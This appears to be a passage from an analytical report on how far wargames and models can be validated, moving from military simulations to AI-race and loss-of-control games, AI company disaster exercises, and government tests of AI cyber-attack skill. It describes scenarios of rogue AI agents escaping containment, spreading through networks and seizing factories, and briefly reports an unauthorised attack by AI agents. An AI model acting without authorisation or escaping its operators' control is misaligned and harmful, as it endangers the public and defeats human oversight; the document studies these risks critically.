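The game has three equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither government could do better by changing its own choice alone. In two of them, one government stands firm and the other backs down. In the third, each stands firm with a probability of 10 per cent, so war follows 1 per cent of the time. If both leaders think war is only half as bad, worth −5, the chance of war in the third equilibrium rises to 4 per cent. An analyst could not work out from better missile data which equilibrium the leaders will settle on, and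 would learn little from it about how much they fear a war. Hanley concludes that analysis can eliminate options that won't work, but the decision-maker has to choose among the rest.

Even this assumes that the analyst has the right players and the right options. Structural indeterminacy is uncertainty about which factors belong in the model and how they are connected, and Hanley thinks warfare has a great deal of it. An analyst might model a nuclear crisis with only two presidents, when the outcome could also depend on a false radar warning, a nervous ally or a submarine captain who has lost contact with his capital.

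Oreskes (1994), in *Verification Validation and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argues that a model can be proven true only in a closed system, where nothing from outside can interfere. In Oreskes's example, someone says that if it rains tomorrow she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, and she is out. She meant what she said, but her statement left out everything else that might affect her day. Tanks do not operate in a closed system either, so a weapons test can support a model but never prove it.

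Weapons models also leave out important factors, but analysts are more likely to discover the omissions. Hanley cites research by Barry Watts, which found that 80 to 90 per cent of pilots shot down in Korea and Vietnam did not see their attacker until it was too late to react. A model that compared only radars and missiles would have missed this. Watts could discover it because he had many cases of air combat to study. Analysts of nuclear war have no such cases.

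Hodges ranks models by how much evidence supports them. The highest-ranked models have sound relationships and sound numbers, and he says he has never seen one in policy analysis. Combat models have some evidence to support them but depend on guesses for nearly every specific. He calls modelling without any evidence "theology".

### Errors in a model with 5,000 variables

Modellers often add detail to make a simulation more accurate, although each new variable brings its own error. Hanley gives a rule for the total, which is to multiply the error of a typical variable by the square root of the number of variables. For 5,000 variables with errors of about 10 per cent:

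0.1 × √5,000 ≈ 7

He concludes that the model's answer is accurate to within a factor of about 7. The multiplication is correct, but the meaning of the 7 depends on how the model combines its variables.

Suppose a model adds its inputs, such as the loads of 5,000 trucks that each carry 10 tons, give or take one ton. Some trucks carry more than expected and others less, so the errors largely cancel. The total is 50,000 tons, with a typical error of 1 × √5,000, or about 71 tons. That is only 0.14 per cent of the total, so the model is extremely accurate here.

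If the model multiplies its variables, their errors add up on a logarithmic scale, so the typical error is a factor of e^7.07, or about 1,200.

| Number of variables, each with a 10% error | Typical error if the model adds them | Typical error if the model multiplies them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | A factor of 1.2 |
| 100 | 1% | A factor of 2.7 |
| 380 | 0.5% | A factor of 7 |
| 5,000 | 0.14% | A factor of about 1,200 |

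The rule is the standard approximation for the relative error of a product. It works for products of a few variables but breaks down once the total error is large. With four variables it gives 20 per cent, which is close to the true figure. No simulation multiplies 5,000 numbers in a single chain. Most multiply a few at a time, as the CSIS missile rule does, and then add up the results of many engagements, so the total error depends on how each model is structured.

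Hanley cites page 880 of Koopman's paper for the rule, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention it. The abstract covers states, transitions and the assumptions behind them. Any correct version of the rule would have to specify how the variables combine.

Both calculations also assume that the errors are independent. If somebody weighed all 5,000 trucks on a scale that read 10 per cent low, the total would be 10 per cent too low however many trucks there were. If the errors were only partly shared, with a correlation of 0.25 between trucks, the typical error in the total would rise from 0.14 per cent to 5 per cent. Combat models are at risk of shared errors because many of their hit rates come from similar tests with calm crews.

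Hanley adds that human behaviour often follows power laws, in which extreme events are so common that the standard deviation is infinite. The law of large numbers still holds in such cases as long as the average is finite, although errors cancel more slowly, so Hanley is wrong to say that it fails.

His advice to prefer simple models whose errors somebody has estimated is good, even though the figure of 7 is not. He also describes a cruder rule that American operations researchers used in the Second World War. They doubted that a change would improve operations unless their calculated result was at least three times better than the observed one. They called this "hemibel thinking", after half a bel, which is a factor of about 3.2. The rule doesn't depend on how the variables combine, but it requires an observed result.

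### Three accounts of validity

Dupuy would call a model valid only if it consistently reproduced the results of past battles. Judging by predictive accuracy lets a sceptic repeat the comparison without trusting whoever built the model. However, it cannot distinguish a careful game about nuclear war from a careless one, because both fail that test.

The working group led by Downes-Martin judged a game by its design, conduct and reporting, which reviewers can inspect even if the war never happens. It also studied what it called malign wargames, which appear valid but lead the decision-maker to a bad decision. It borrowed three warning signs from David Goodstein's book on scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their experiments precisely. The group said wargaming clearly has all three. It recommended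 an independent review board and said sponsors may play Red but should not play Blue or decide the results of moves.

These are good defences against a rigged game but not against an honest mistake, and the group itself calls its definitions necessary but insufficient.

Bigelow and Davis offer a third account, for models whose structure or data are very uncertain. They want analysts to explain such a model as a story that experts can follow. They also want analysts to run it across the whole range of plausible assumptions, changing the uncertain inputs together instead of one at a time, which they call exploratory analysis.

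In a made-up example, a plan to supply an island depends on the length of warning, the state of the port and the number of enemy submarines, each with three possible values. Starting from a standard case and changing one input at a time takes seven runs, while trying every combination takes 27. If the plan fails only when warning is short and the port is closed, three of the 27 runs reveal the failure but none of the seven do. Nobody knows how likely each combination is, so three failures in 27 runs don't mean that the plan has an 11 per cent chance of failing.

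Bigelow and Davis would let analysts describe such a model as "valid for exploratory analysis". This is more informative than calling it invalid, but people who quote the study later may shorten the phrase to "valid". Exploratory analysis also covers only the factors that somebody put into the model, so if nobody thought of the enemy bribing the harbour master, none of the 27 runs will include it.

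Davis's definition of validation includes how much confidence to place in the assessment. He imagines an analyst briefing a commander about jamming an enemy missile system. The analyst says the air force should lose between 0.5 and 1 per cent of its aircraft per sortie if the analysts have understood the system correctly. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that the enemy has changed the equipment, in which case losses would be about 1 to 2 per cent. The commander can see which number came from measurement and which from judgement. Analysts could present a crisis game in the same way, although nearly everything in it would come from judgement.

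Davis and Blumenthal's *The Base of Sand Problem* traces many of the problems in combat modelling to the lack of a proper military science. Analysts used models to produce answers when they should have treated some of them as theories to test and improve. This is a good criticism of models of movement and attrition, which analysts can test against exercises and past battles. It is less helpful for modelling a president's decision about nuclear weapons, which nobody could test even with a better science.

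### Whether a sponsor's acceptance counts

In its definitions, the working group also mentions whether the sponsor, who commissioned the game, accepts it as valid. Downes-Martin, in his paper for the group, lists this under a game's utility, not its validity.

Sponsor acceptance should not count as part of a game's validity. A malign game succeeds when the sponsor believes it is valid, so if acceptance counted, fooling the sponsor would make the game more valid. A sponsor may also reject a good game because the result is embarrassing. The group advises designers to keep a game as consistent with the sponsor's preconceptions as they can without letting those preconceptions drive the design or the analysis. Following this advice may get a report read, but the need for it shows that sponsors accept games partly for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

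If a valid model must be adequate for a purpose, somebody has to state the purpose and the tolerable error, and the sponsor is usually the right person to do so. But once the army, as sponsor, has chosen a tolerance of five percentage points, it cannot decide whether the tank's hit rate falls within it.

Davis separates the two questions by treating official acceptance as accreditation. He wants the officials who accredit a model to tell analysts which conclusions they should and should not try to draw from it, and which sensitivity tests they have to show. The sponsor's approval would then limit what people can claim based on the model.

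### Six uses for an unvalidated model

Hodges calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if there are no data to settle the matter. He lists six ways to use one without faulty logic:

1. It can help with bookkeeping. A RAND program called DRIVE, which scheduled repairs for the US Air Force, also showed managers where their broken and working parts were.
2. It can run part of a management system. DRIVE assumed that parts failed more predictably than they really did, but the Air Force could judge it by whether repairs went well.
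3. It can support an a fortiori argument, in which a conclusion reached under favourable assumptions holds even more strongly under real, harsher ones.
4. It can help people think, by suggesting ideas that they then check in some other way.
5. It can help sell an idea. An architect's scale model shows how a building will look, provided nobody tries to live in it.
6. It can train people. Telegraph poles passing the window of a railway simulator can flicker distractingly, so some designers replace them with zebra stripes.

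Each use needs its own test. The test for the zebra stripes, which are deliberately unrealistic, is whether drivers learn to drive. DRIVE should be judged by the state of the repairs, and Hodges warns against testing such a system inside its own model, where its false assumptions are true.

Most crisis games belong under the fourth use, where Hodges holds that a bad model's numbers only illustrate its assumptions unless some other argument supports them. He imagines his 15-year-old nephew filling in the numbers on a set of blank briefing charts. The researchers would throw out any chart they could not explain and investigate the rest. Hodges thinks combat modellers do much the same when they change a model until its output looks reasonable. If an analyst can find a plausible explanation for almost any number, finding one is not evidence that the number is right.

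One advantage of a crisis game is that its ideas come from people trying to beat each other. If a player finds a flaw in a plan, planners can check it against maps, laws and timetables. But this kind of check cannot justify using the share of runs that end in war as a forecast.

### Why Janus can reject a weapon but not recommend one

One of Hodges's colleagues at RAND defended Janus, the simulation that Ingber compared with exercise data, on the grounds that it "limits the bullshit" of people promoting new technology. Hodges treats this as an a fortiori argument with three parts:

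1. Under the model's assumptions, one option is better. Janus finds that an exotic new weapon is not worth buying.
2. Those assumptions form a boundary on the real situation. In Janus the weapon works as advertised and nothing breaks, so real combat will be no kinder to it.
3. Reality departs from the assumptions in a direction that strengthens the conclusion. Breakdowns, mud and frightened crews will make the weapon perform worse.

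Suppose the army will buy a new missile only if it destroys at least ten tanks in a typical battle, and in Janus it destroys six. If combat can only lower that figure, the army can reject the missile without knowing by how much. A second missile destroys 14 tanks in Janus. Combat might reduce this to 13 or to three, and Janus gives no way to tell which, so the simulation can never establish that a weapon meets the requirement.

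The rejection also depends on Janus favoring the weapon in every way that matters. If the missile works mainly by frightening crews into abandoning their vehicles, a simulation that doesn't model fear will underrate it, and the second part of the argument fails.

Comparing two weapons requires the further assumption that combat won't reverse their order. Suppose the new missile destroys six tanks in Janus and the old one eight. If combat cuts the new missile's score to five and the old one's to four, an army that relied on Janus would have rejected the better weapon, even though combat was harder on the new missile than Janus was, because it was harder still on the old one.

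Hodges says that a fortiori arguments are usually impossible to make, however much effort analysts put in, and that complicated models make them harder because nobody can tell which way each assumption shifts the result. He says analysts can check the third part by running the model with harsher numbers, but only if its sole fault is that some numbers are unknown.

Strategic games usually fail at the third part. Analysts know that mud makes a weapon perform worse, but they don't know whether fear makes a leader more or less likely to fire first. The argument works better for plans than for leaders' choices. If a plan for an allied response collapses even when every player has perfect communications and an afternoon to talk, worse communications would probably not save it.

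### Partial tests of strategic games

Hanley thinks gaming has shown predictive value, so he would reject the claim that nobody can check strategic games. He says, for example, that games the US Joint Staff ran during the Vietnam War anticipated the Tet offensive. He also describes a game that the Strategic Studies Group, a team working for the head of the US Navy, ran in February 1990, six months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The game began with Iraq invading both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. According to Hanley, it correctly anticipated what would drive the Soviet response. It also showed that the United States was short of transport for moving its forces overseas and that the Navy had too few precision weapons.

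As in Crimson Contagion, the designers chose the event and the shortages already existed, so neither counts as a prediction. The Soviet response is much better evidence, because Soviet leaders made a real choice and the Red team had no earlier script to follow. But this was one game out of many, and Hanley does not list the factors the game got right or say what else the players expected. He also worked for the group for years, including as its deputy director.

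Some partial tests are more systematic. Green's role-players predicted the outcomes of real disputes better than people who only read about them, and SIGNAL's random assignment can show whether a change in weapons changes what players do. Hanley also supports treating an expert player as a measuring instrument whose reliability analysts include in their theory. For example, analysts could score a diplomat's forecasts of trade disputes for ten years and, if they prove accurate, give more weight to her choices in a game.

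These tests show that some strategic questions are easier to check than others. Governments often mobilise troops or answer a border attack, and the data set that SIGNAL's designers mention has 482 crises. If players in a game answer mobilisation with mobilisation nine times out of ten, an analyst can look up how often real governments have done so. A large mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the game, but a match would support it only modestly, because governments in 1925 had different weapons and information.

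Partial tests do little to validate how a wargame represents the decision to use nuclear weapons. A model that always predicted "no nuclear use" would match every crisis since 1945, even if it represented none of the reasons leaders held back. A diplomat's record on trade disputes would show only that she understands those disputes. To rely on her judgment in a nuclear game, an analyst has to assume that leaders make both kinds of decision in much the same way, and only nuclear crises could test that assumption.

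## Games about AI races and loss of control

Designers of a game about advanced AI have to invent the technology as well as guess what leaders would do. They decide how fast it improves, how likely it is to be safe and what it does once nobody can stop it. Designers of a nuclear crisis game also have to guess how leaders would act, but they know what a nuclear weapon does. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Britain and the United States began developing in 2018, players race to build advanced AI. RAND's "Day After AGI" games start later, with an AI crisis under way and officials having to advise the president.

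### How Intelligence Rising works

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 plays of the game between September 2020 and July 2024. Most groups had 8 to 12 players. The game usually has four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), larger groups can add another company, and a play takes four to five hours.

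Each turn covers two years:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Without knowing what the others will do, each team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort. A policy action can be anything the players think of, from a visa scheme to a blockade. Teams can keep their choices secret.
3. The facilitator decides the results of all the actions at once and describes the new state of the world.

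Teams do research to move up a technology tree with four levels. One branch covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The tree ends with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New technologies bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a die roll typically decides whether it is safe.

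Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this a tabletop exercise, but the players' decisions change what happens next, which makes it a wargame.

Adjudication depends heavily on the facilitator, because no rulebook can cover everything players might propose. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He may well have been right, but if China had invaded later in that session, his ruling would have been part of the cause.

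### Who collected the data, and how

Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox facilitated the 43 plays. All three had helped design the game, and they wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any. The facilitators were meant to fill in a form about the main events after each play, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the plays.

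Saeri gave each facilitator their old forms to reread. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their views. The group sorted the answers into clusters and discussed them.

The result is an orderly record of what three people remember and believe, with few numbers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that things happened in "most games", "quite a few games" or "a large minority of games", which is too vague for a reader to work out a rate. They had some data they could have used for this, because the form asked facilitators to rank how strongly eleven themes, including military threats and espionage, had featured.

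Most players heard about the game by word of mouth. Five plays took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. In at least 25 of the 43 plays, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this expertise makes the players' actions more realistic. Their shared background also means that many groups probably arrived with similar beliefs about AI. Twenty-one plays took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

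Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. People who run a game they designed push its story "explicitly and implicitly" in particular directions. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they shared lessons between plays, so their impressions are not independent. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent Europeans and North Americans. Start-ups have only a minor part in the game, although they were building many of the best AI products by 2024. The researchers would like other teams to design and run similar games, which would show how much of the story depends on the three facilitators.

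### Which findings come from the players

The study concludes that races to build advanced AI are destabilising and that good outcomes almost always require rivals to cooperate. Some of its supporting findings come from the rules or the facilitators' rulings, and others from choices players were free to make differently.

| Finding | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances faster than governments can respond | Rules | The designers made companies pull ahead unless governments act early |
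| Elections disrupt American strategy | Rules and players | The United States has an election every two turns, decided partly by dice |
| The ending is bad if several teams deploy and one system is unsafe | Rules | Each team rolls separately for safety |
| Nationalising a company is easier in China | Facilitators | American attempts had to pass extra checks |
| Chip shortages slow AI but don't stop it | Facilitators | They decide how much a blockade reduces research |
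| Companies side with their home government | Players | Nobody told them to |
| The side that is behind attacks the leader | Players | The rules reward winning the race |
| Teams break agreements to slow down | Players | Facilitators asked each team in secret whether it would comply |
| No team delays deployment for safety | Players | Facilitators nearly always offered the choice |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that policy was slow and reactive, but much of that slowness comes from the game's rules. Each team gets two policy actions per two-year turn, while a real government can regulate chips, prosecute fraud and negotiate a treaty in the same month. The players' choices also contributed, since some government teams were still working on misinformation when the companies were close to radically transformative AI.

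The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be, so that players would leave thinking it might be fast. They were later surprised to find that the faster schedule was more accurate than their own expectations. This supports their technology tree, which anyone can compare with real AI progress, but the players had no part in choosing the schedule.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say we should all find it "unacceptable" that the fate of humanity so often came down to a die roll, but they wrote the die roll into the game. Their rules also guarantee that more deployments are more dangerous. Suppose each team's system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The chance of a safe ending is then 80 per cent if one team deploys, 64 per cent if two do, and 51 per cent if three do. More deployments may also be more dangerous with real AI systems, but the game assumes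 this and so can't be evidence for it.

The facilitators' rulings reflect what they already believed about the two countries. An American team that wanted to nationalise a company might have to pass a check representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. The ruling is sensible, but it makes it unsurprising that nationalisation was easier in China.

People playing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often spent most of their turns at the same table, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams. But the players were mostly Western, so this shows how they imagine China. The same applies to the finding that China behaved more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, so there is little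 reason to trust their portrayal of the Chinese leadership.

The study's most striking result is that no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns. The study doesn't say exactly how many teams had the choice. If it was 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of a delay would run from 0 to 9 per cent, so the result would be solid as a description of how people play this game. (Some groups did pause development at an earlier stage, and those plays often ended better.)

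The finding that teams never waited is less solid as a description of real companies. The choice usually came at the end of an afternoon, when a team could win by deploying and the game would end before it faced the consequences. SIGNAL's players also behaved differently in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Intelligence Rising's designers could test for this effect by randomly choosing half the groups to play two more turns after deployment. If those teams still never waited, the finding would be much stronger.

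Similar doubts apply to attacks by the side that is behind in the race. The facilitators saw enough of these to become more worried about a war over AI. Their reasoning is plausible, because a state that expects a rival's AI to end its independence has a motive to strike before the rival can deploy it. However, a team about to lose a game also has a motive to try something desperate, and nobody gets hurt if it fails.

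### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND runs its games through a platform called Infinite Potential. They last two hours, typically have 10 to 16 players and need no preparation. The players work through a crisis that RAND has written in advance.

| Study | Games | When played | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | Robot Insurgency |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control |
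| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |
| Economic impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |

The Robot Insurgency games deal most directly with an AI system that has escaped control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

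In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, a week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

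RAND wrote both turns of Robot Insurgency beforehand, so the agents spread regardless of what the players recommend in the first turn. This makes it a tabletop exercise, although RAND calls the series both a game and a tabletop exercise.

The four groups had between 11 and 14 players each, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while the third group's 12 players included one official and nine junior analysts. A note-taker recorded the issues players argued about and the capabilities and plans they wanted. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then compared the notes.

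The players mainly wanted to find out who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both, so they looked for measures that would help either way, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

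Players also wanted a private channel to the Chinese government, ways to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them, and backups for finance, food and health care. In two of the games, they discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

RAND's loss-of-control study covers more kinds of crisis. Its 26 games all assume that AGI has advanced faster than governance. The report collects the preparations and plans that players thought they would need when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control" might collapse.

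In the games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played American policymakers. They struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond, and found gaps in coordination between federal and state governments and between the United States and its allies.

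RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* involved former officials, business and civil-society leaders and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could handle. They also worried that income tax revenue would fall just as the government needed to spend more, and that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good way to keep up with China while keeping the country stable.

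Adding up the games in these reports could count some of them twice, because the loss-of-control study and the economic study both include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap. The loss-of-control study's 26 games cover five scenarios, with at least one game for each, so up to 22 of them could also be in the economic study. Together, the two studies cover between 30 and 52 separate games.

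RAND has used the same method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played members of a Cabinet. Another RAND game, Tsunami, is about national leaders trying to develop AGI and fit it into their societies under economic and military pressure. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) draws lessons from it about how countries might behave and how to design such games.

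### Plans, governments and AI behaviour

The claims that come out of all these games need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence from Intelligence Rising | Evidence from RAND's crisis games |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lack a plan or the authority to act | Little, since players seldom hold the posts they play | The judgement of players, some of whom have worked in government |
| Governments would act in a certain way | Players' choices against live opponents, in a game they want to win | Recommendations from players who all advise the same government |
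| AI would act in a certain way | None, because the technology tree, dice and facilitators decide it | None, because RAND's script decides it |

RAND's games are most useful for finding missing plans. A former official may know whether any agency can order a company to switch off its delivery robots, and a colleague with the right access can check by asking to see the plan. The US health department's 2019 pandemic exercise also produced good findings about missing plans, but its agencies played themselves and had to carry out some of their tasks. RAND's players, by contrast, talked for two hours, and only about a third of those in Robot Insurgency had worked in government.

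A player may ask for a plan that already exists but is secret or belongs to an agency the player knows little about. The note-takers were also looking for missing capabilities and plans, and people given that task will almost always report some. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach and produced a list that included disease surveillance and more intelligence gathering. Someone still needs to compare such lists with what governments already have.

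Robot Insurgency's main weakness as evidence of how governments would behave is that every player advises the American president. Players in all four games said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. But nobody played China, so no player could refuse to cooperate or demand a concession over Taiwan in return. The result shows that these Americans would want to cooperate, but not that they would succeed.

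In the societal-warfare study, RAND says players found that hostile propaganda succeeds because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because it is convincing. That audience existed only in the scenario, so the claim is the players' opinion. Researchers could test it much better by surveying real people.

Intelligence Rising does better here because its teams face opponents who can lie to them and frustrate their plans. Tsunami is also designed to study relations between states. But as with SIGNAL, nobody can compare the players' choices in these games with those of real leaders in the same situation.

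None of the games provides evidence about what AI would do. Many Robot Insurgency players thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, which Smith and colleagues attribute to how far the agents had spread in the scenario. But RAND chose how far they had spread, and the same players might have been quite confident if it had confined the agents to three known data centres. Better evidence has to come from tests of AI systems and from real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

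RAND could test how much its recommendations depend on the script by giving different groups different AI agents, some fast and some slow, some silent and some willing to negotiate. If every group asked for the same backup systems, the case for those systems would not depend on guessing the AI's behaviour correctly. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with some of the capabilities that players asked for, which may include a way to identify the attacker quickly. This could show how players would use such a tool, but RAND would still be deciding how well it works in the game.

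### Funders and designers

Downes-Martin's working group listed three warning signs (expected answers, career pressure and results that nobody expects to reproduce), and all three apply to AI games to some degree.

Intelligence Rising is officially meant both to explore possible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. A session in which advanced AI turned out to be easy to manage would serve the first purpose but not the second. The designers sped up AI progress, which shows they wanted players to reach a particular conclusion. That is acceptable in a teaching game but weakens the game as research.

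Smith and colleagues say they "chose to lean into" the risk of losing control because of how large it could be. That is a reasonable way to choose a subject, but every game includes a rogue AI by design, so its appearance isn't evidence of how likely it is.

Some of the funding for these games comes from people who already worry about AI. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, paid for the early part of the Intelligence Rising study. RAND's supporters for Robot Insurgency included Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who has long warned about AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no sign that they influenced these. But donors can still affect which games exist, because those who fear an AI catastrophe will pay for games about one, while hardly anyone will pay for games in which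 nothing goes wrong.

RAND says it paid for the societal-warfare and economic studies from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts. Those studies were equally pessimistic about how ready governments are. This suggests that donors influence the conclusions less than the format does, since every game begins with a crisis and ends with a list of what was missing.

Career pressure is harder to see from outside. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising received a fixed fee for paid sessions, although they often worked without one. A more important incentive is that they and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence specialise in the consequences of advanced AI. A researcher there who concluded that AGI hardly matters would be arguing against their own job. The same is true of specialists in most fields, and it doesn't show that anyone distorted a result, but it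 is a good reason to have outsiders check the work. Smith and colleagues thank reviewers they describe as colleagues, whereas Downes-Martin's group wanted an independent board.

The results of Intelligence Rising would be difficult to reproduce because its facilitators handled matters such as nationalisation and the safety of AI systems differently. RAND's results would be easier to reproduce because it runs each scenario several times with different people, and its later studies use a standard template for notes. However, it made small changes to Robot Insurgency over the course of the runs.

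The weak step at RAND is turning the notes into findings. Analysts decide which remarks were important, and in Robot Insurgency they included capabilities that players had only implied they needed. In the economic study, an internal AI tool combined the notes, and RAND reviewed the output for accuracy and completeness. RAND could check this step with little extra work by giving the same notes to two groups of analysts who do not confer, and publishing how many of their main findings match.

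### Private exercises at AI companies

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe. According to Ya Libnan's reprint of the article, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

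These exercises seem to be mainly about politics. The executives are preparing for a public revolt against AI, and much of their planning is about how to educate members of Congress. They don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

Some later coverage was less precise about this. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes the companies as gaming out scenarios in which a rogue AI wreaks havoc on infrastructure, which makes the exercises sound more like Robot Insurgency. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* stays closer to the original Axios report. Both articles rely on Axios, so the three should be counted as one source.

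It would be irresponsible for an AI company not to rehearse a disaster, and a private exercise that only helps its own staff misleads nobody. The trouble would start if a company used the results to persuade Congress. All three warning signs are stronger here than at RAND:

- **Expected answers:** According to Axios, many leading researchers and executives believe that a major incident is inevitable. The planners also assume that any attempt to shut down AI will run into serious difficulties, which is a convenient assumption for a company that sells it.
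- **Career pressure:** The participants' salaries, and often their shares, depend on the laws they are discussing.
- **Results that nobody can reproduce:** Axios names no scenario, rules or list of players that an outsider could use to repeat an exercise.

If an executive tells a Senate committee that switching off AI systems made the crisis worse in the company's exercises, the senators should ask who decided that it got worse. If company staff wrote that outcome into the scenario, the exercise adds no evidence beyond the company's opinion. In a fairer test, outsiders would write the scenario and decide the results, and the company would publish its expectations before play began.

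### Preparation and prediction

The designers' best defence is that their games are meant to prepare people and don't claim to predict anything. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to rely mainly on policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, and they think officials who have already thought about one will do better. Rich Girven, who worked on several of RAND's studies, calls preparedness "a discipline" that people have to practise in advance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game.

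This defence works well for some of the results. An official who discovers in a game that she doesn't know whom to call can find out afterwards, even if the game's rogue AI was unrealistic. The defence also fits Hodges's view that people can use an unvalidated model to find ideas to check in other ways.

However, preparation costs money, and deciding what to prepare for requires some prediction. Suppose that manual backups for the water supply cost $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage in an attack by a rogue AI. If they had no other use, they would be worth buying only if the chance of such an attack during their working life were above 5 per cent, and no game can provide that probability. But if the backups would prevent the same damage in an ordinary cyberattack, and the chance of one is 10 per cent, they are worth buying even if no AI ever goes rogue. The measures that Robot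 Insurgency players favoured regardless of the attacker are therefore the easiest of their proposals to defend.

The defence doesn't cover everything in the Intelligence Rising study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states, and they say they have become more willing to accept China winning the race if such an agreement is in place. These conclusions depend on predictions about what China and the United States would do with and without an agreement. The agreement might still be a good idea, but governments considering it would learn more from how states have kept or broken past arms-control agreements than from players who broke their promises in the last minutes of a game.

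## What AI tests and the 2026 incidents can check

The designers of a loss-of-control game decide that an AI system can break into computers, that it does so without permission and that nobody stops it in time. By the autumn of 2026, analysts could compare some of these decisions with evidence from outside the games. A catastrophe of this kind needs most or all of the following to be true:

1. The AI has the skill to do serious damage.
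2. It acts without authorisation.
3. Containment fails, and the AI reaches systems its operators meant to keep it away from.
4. People notice too late, or respond too slowly.
5. Governments fail to act, or act badly.

There is a lot of evidence on the first premise and almost none on the last.

### Skill in a simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a practice network called The Last Ones. AISI says the network has about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

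In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 in the earlier results reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

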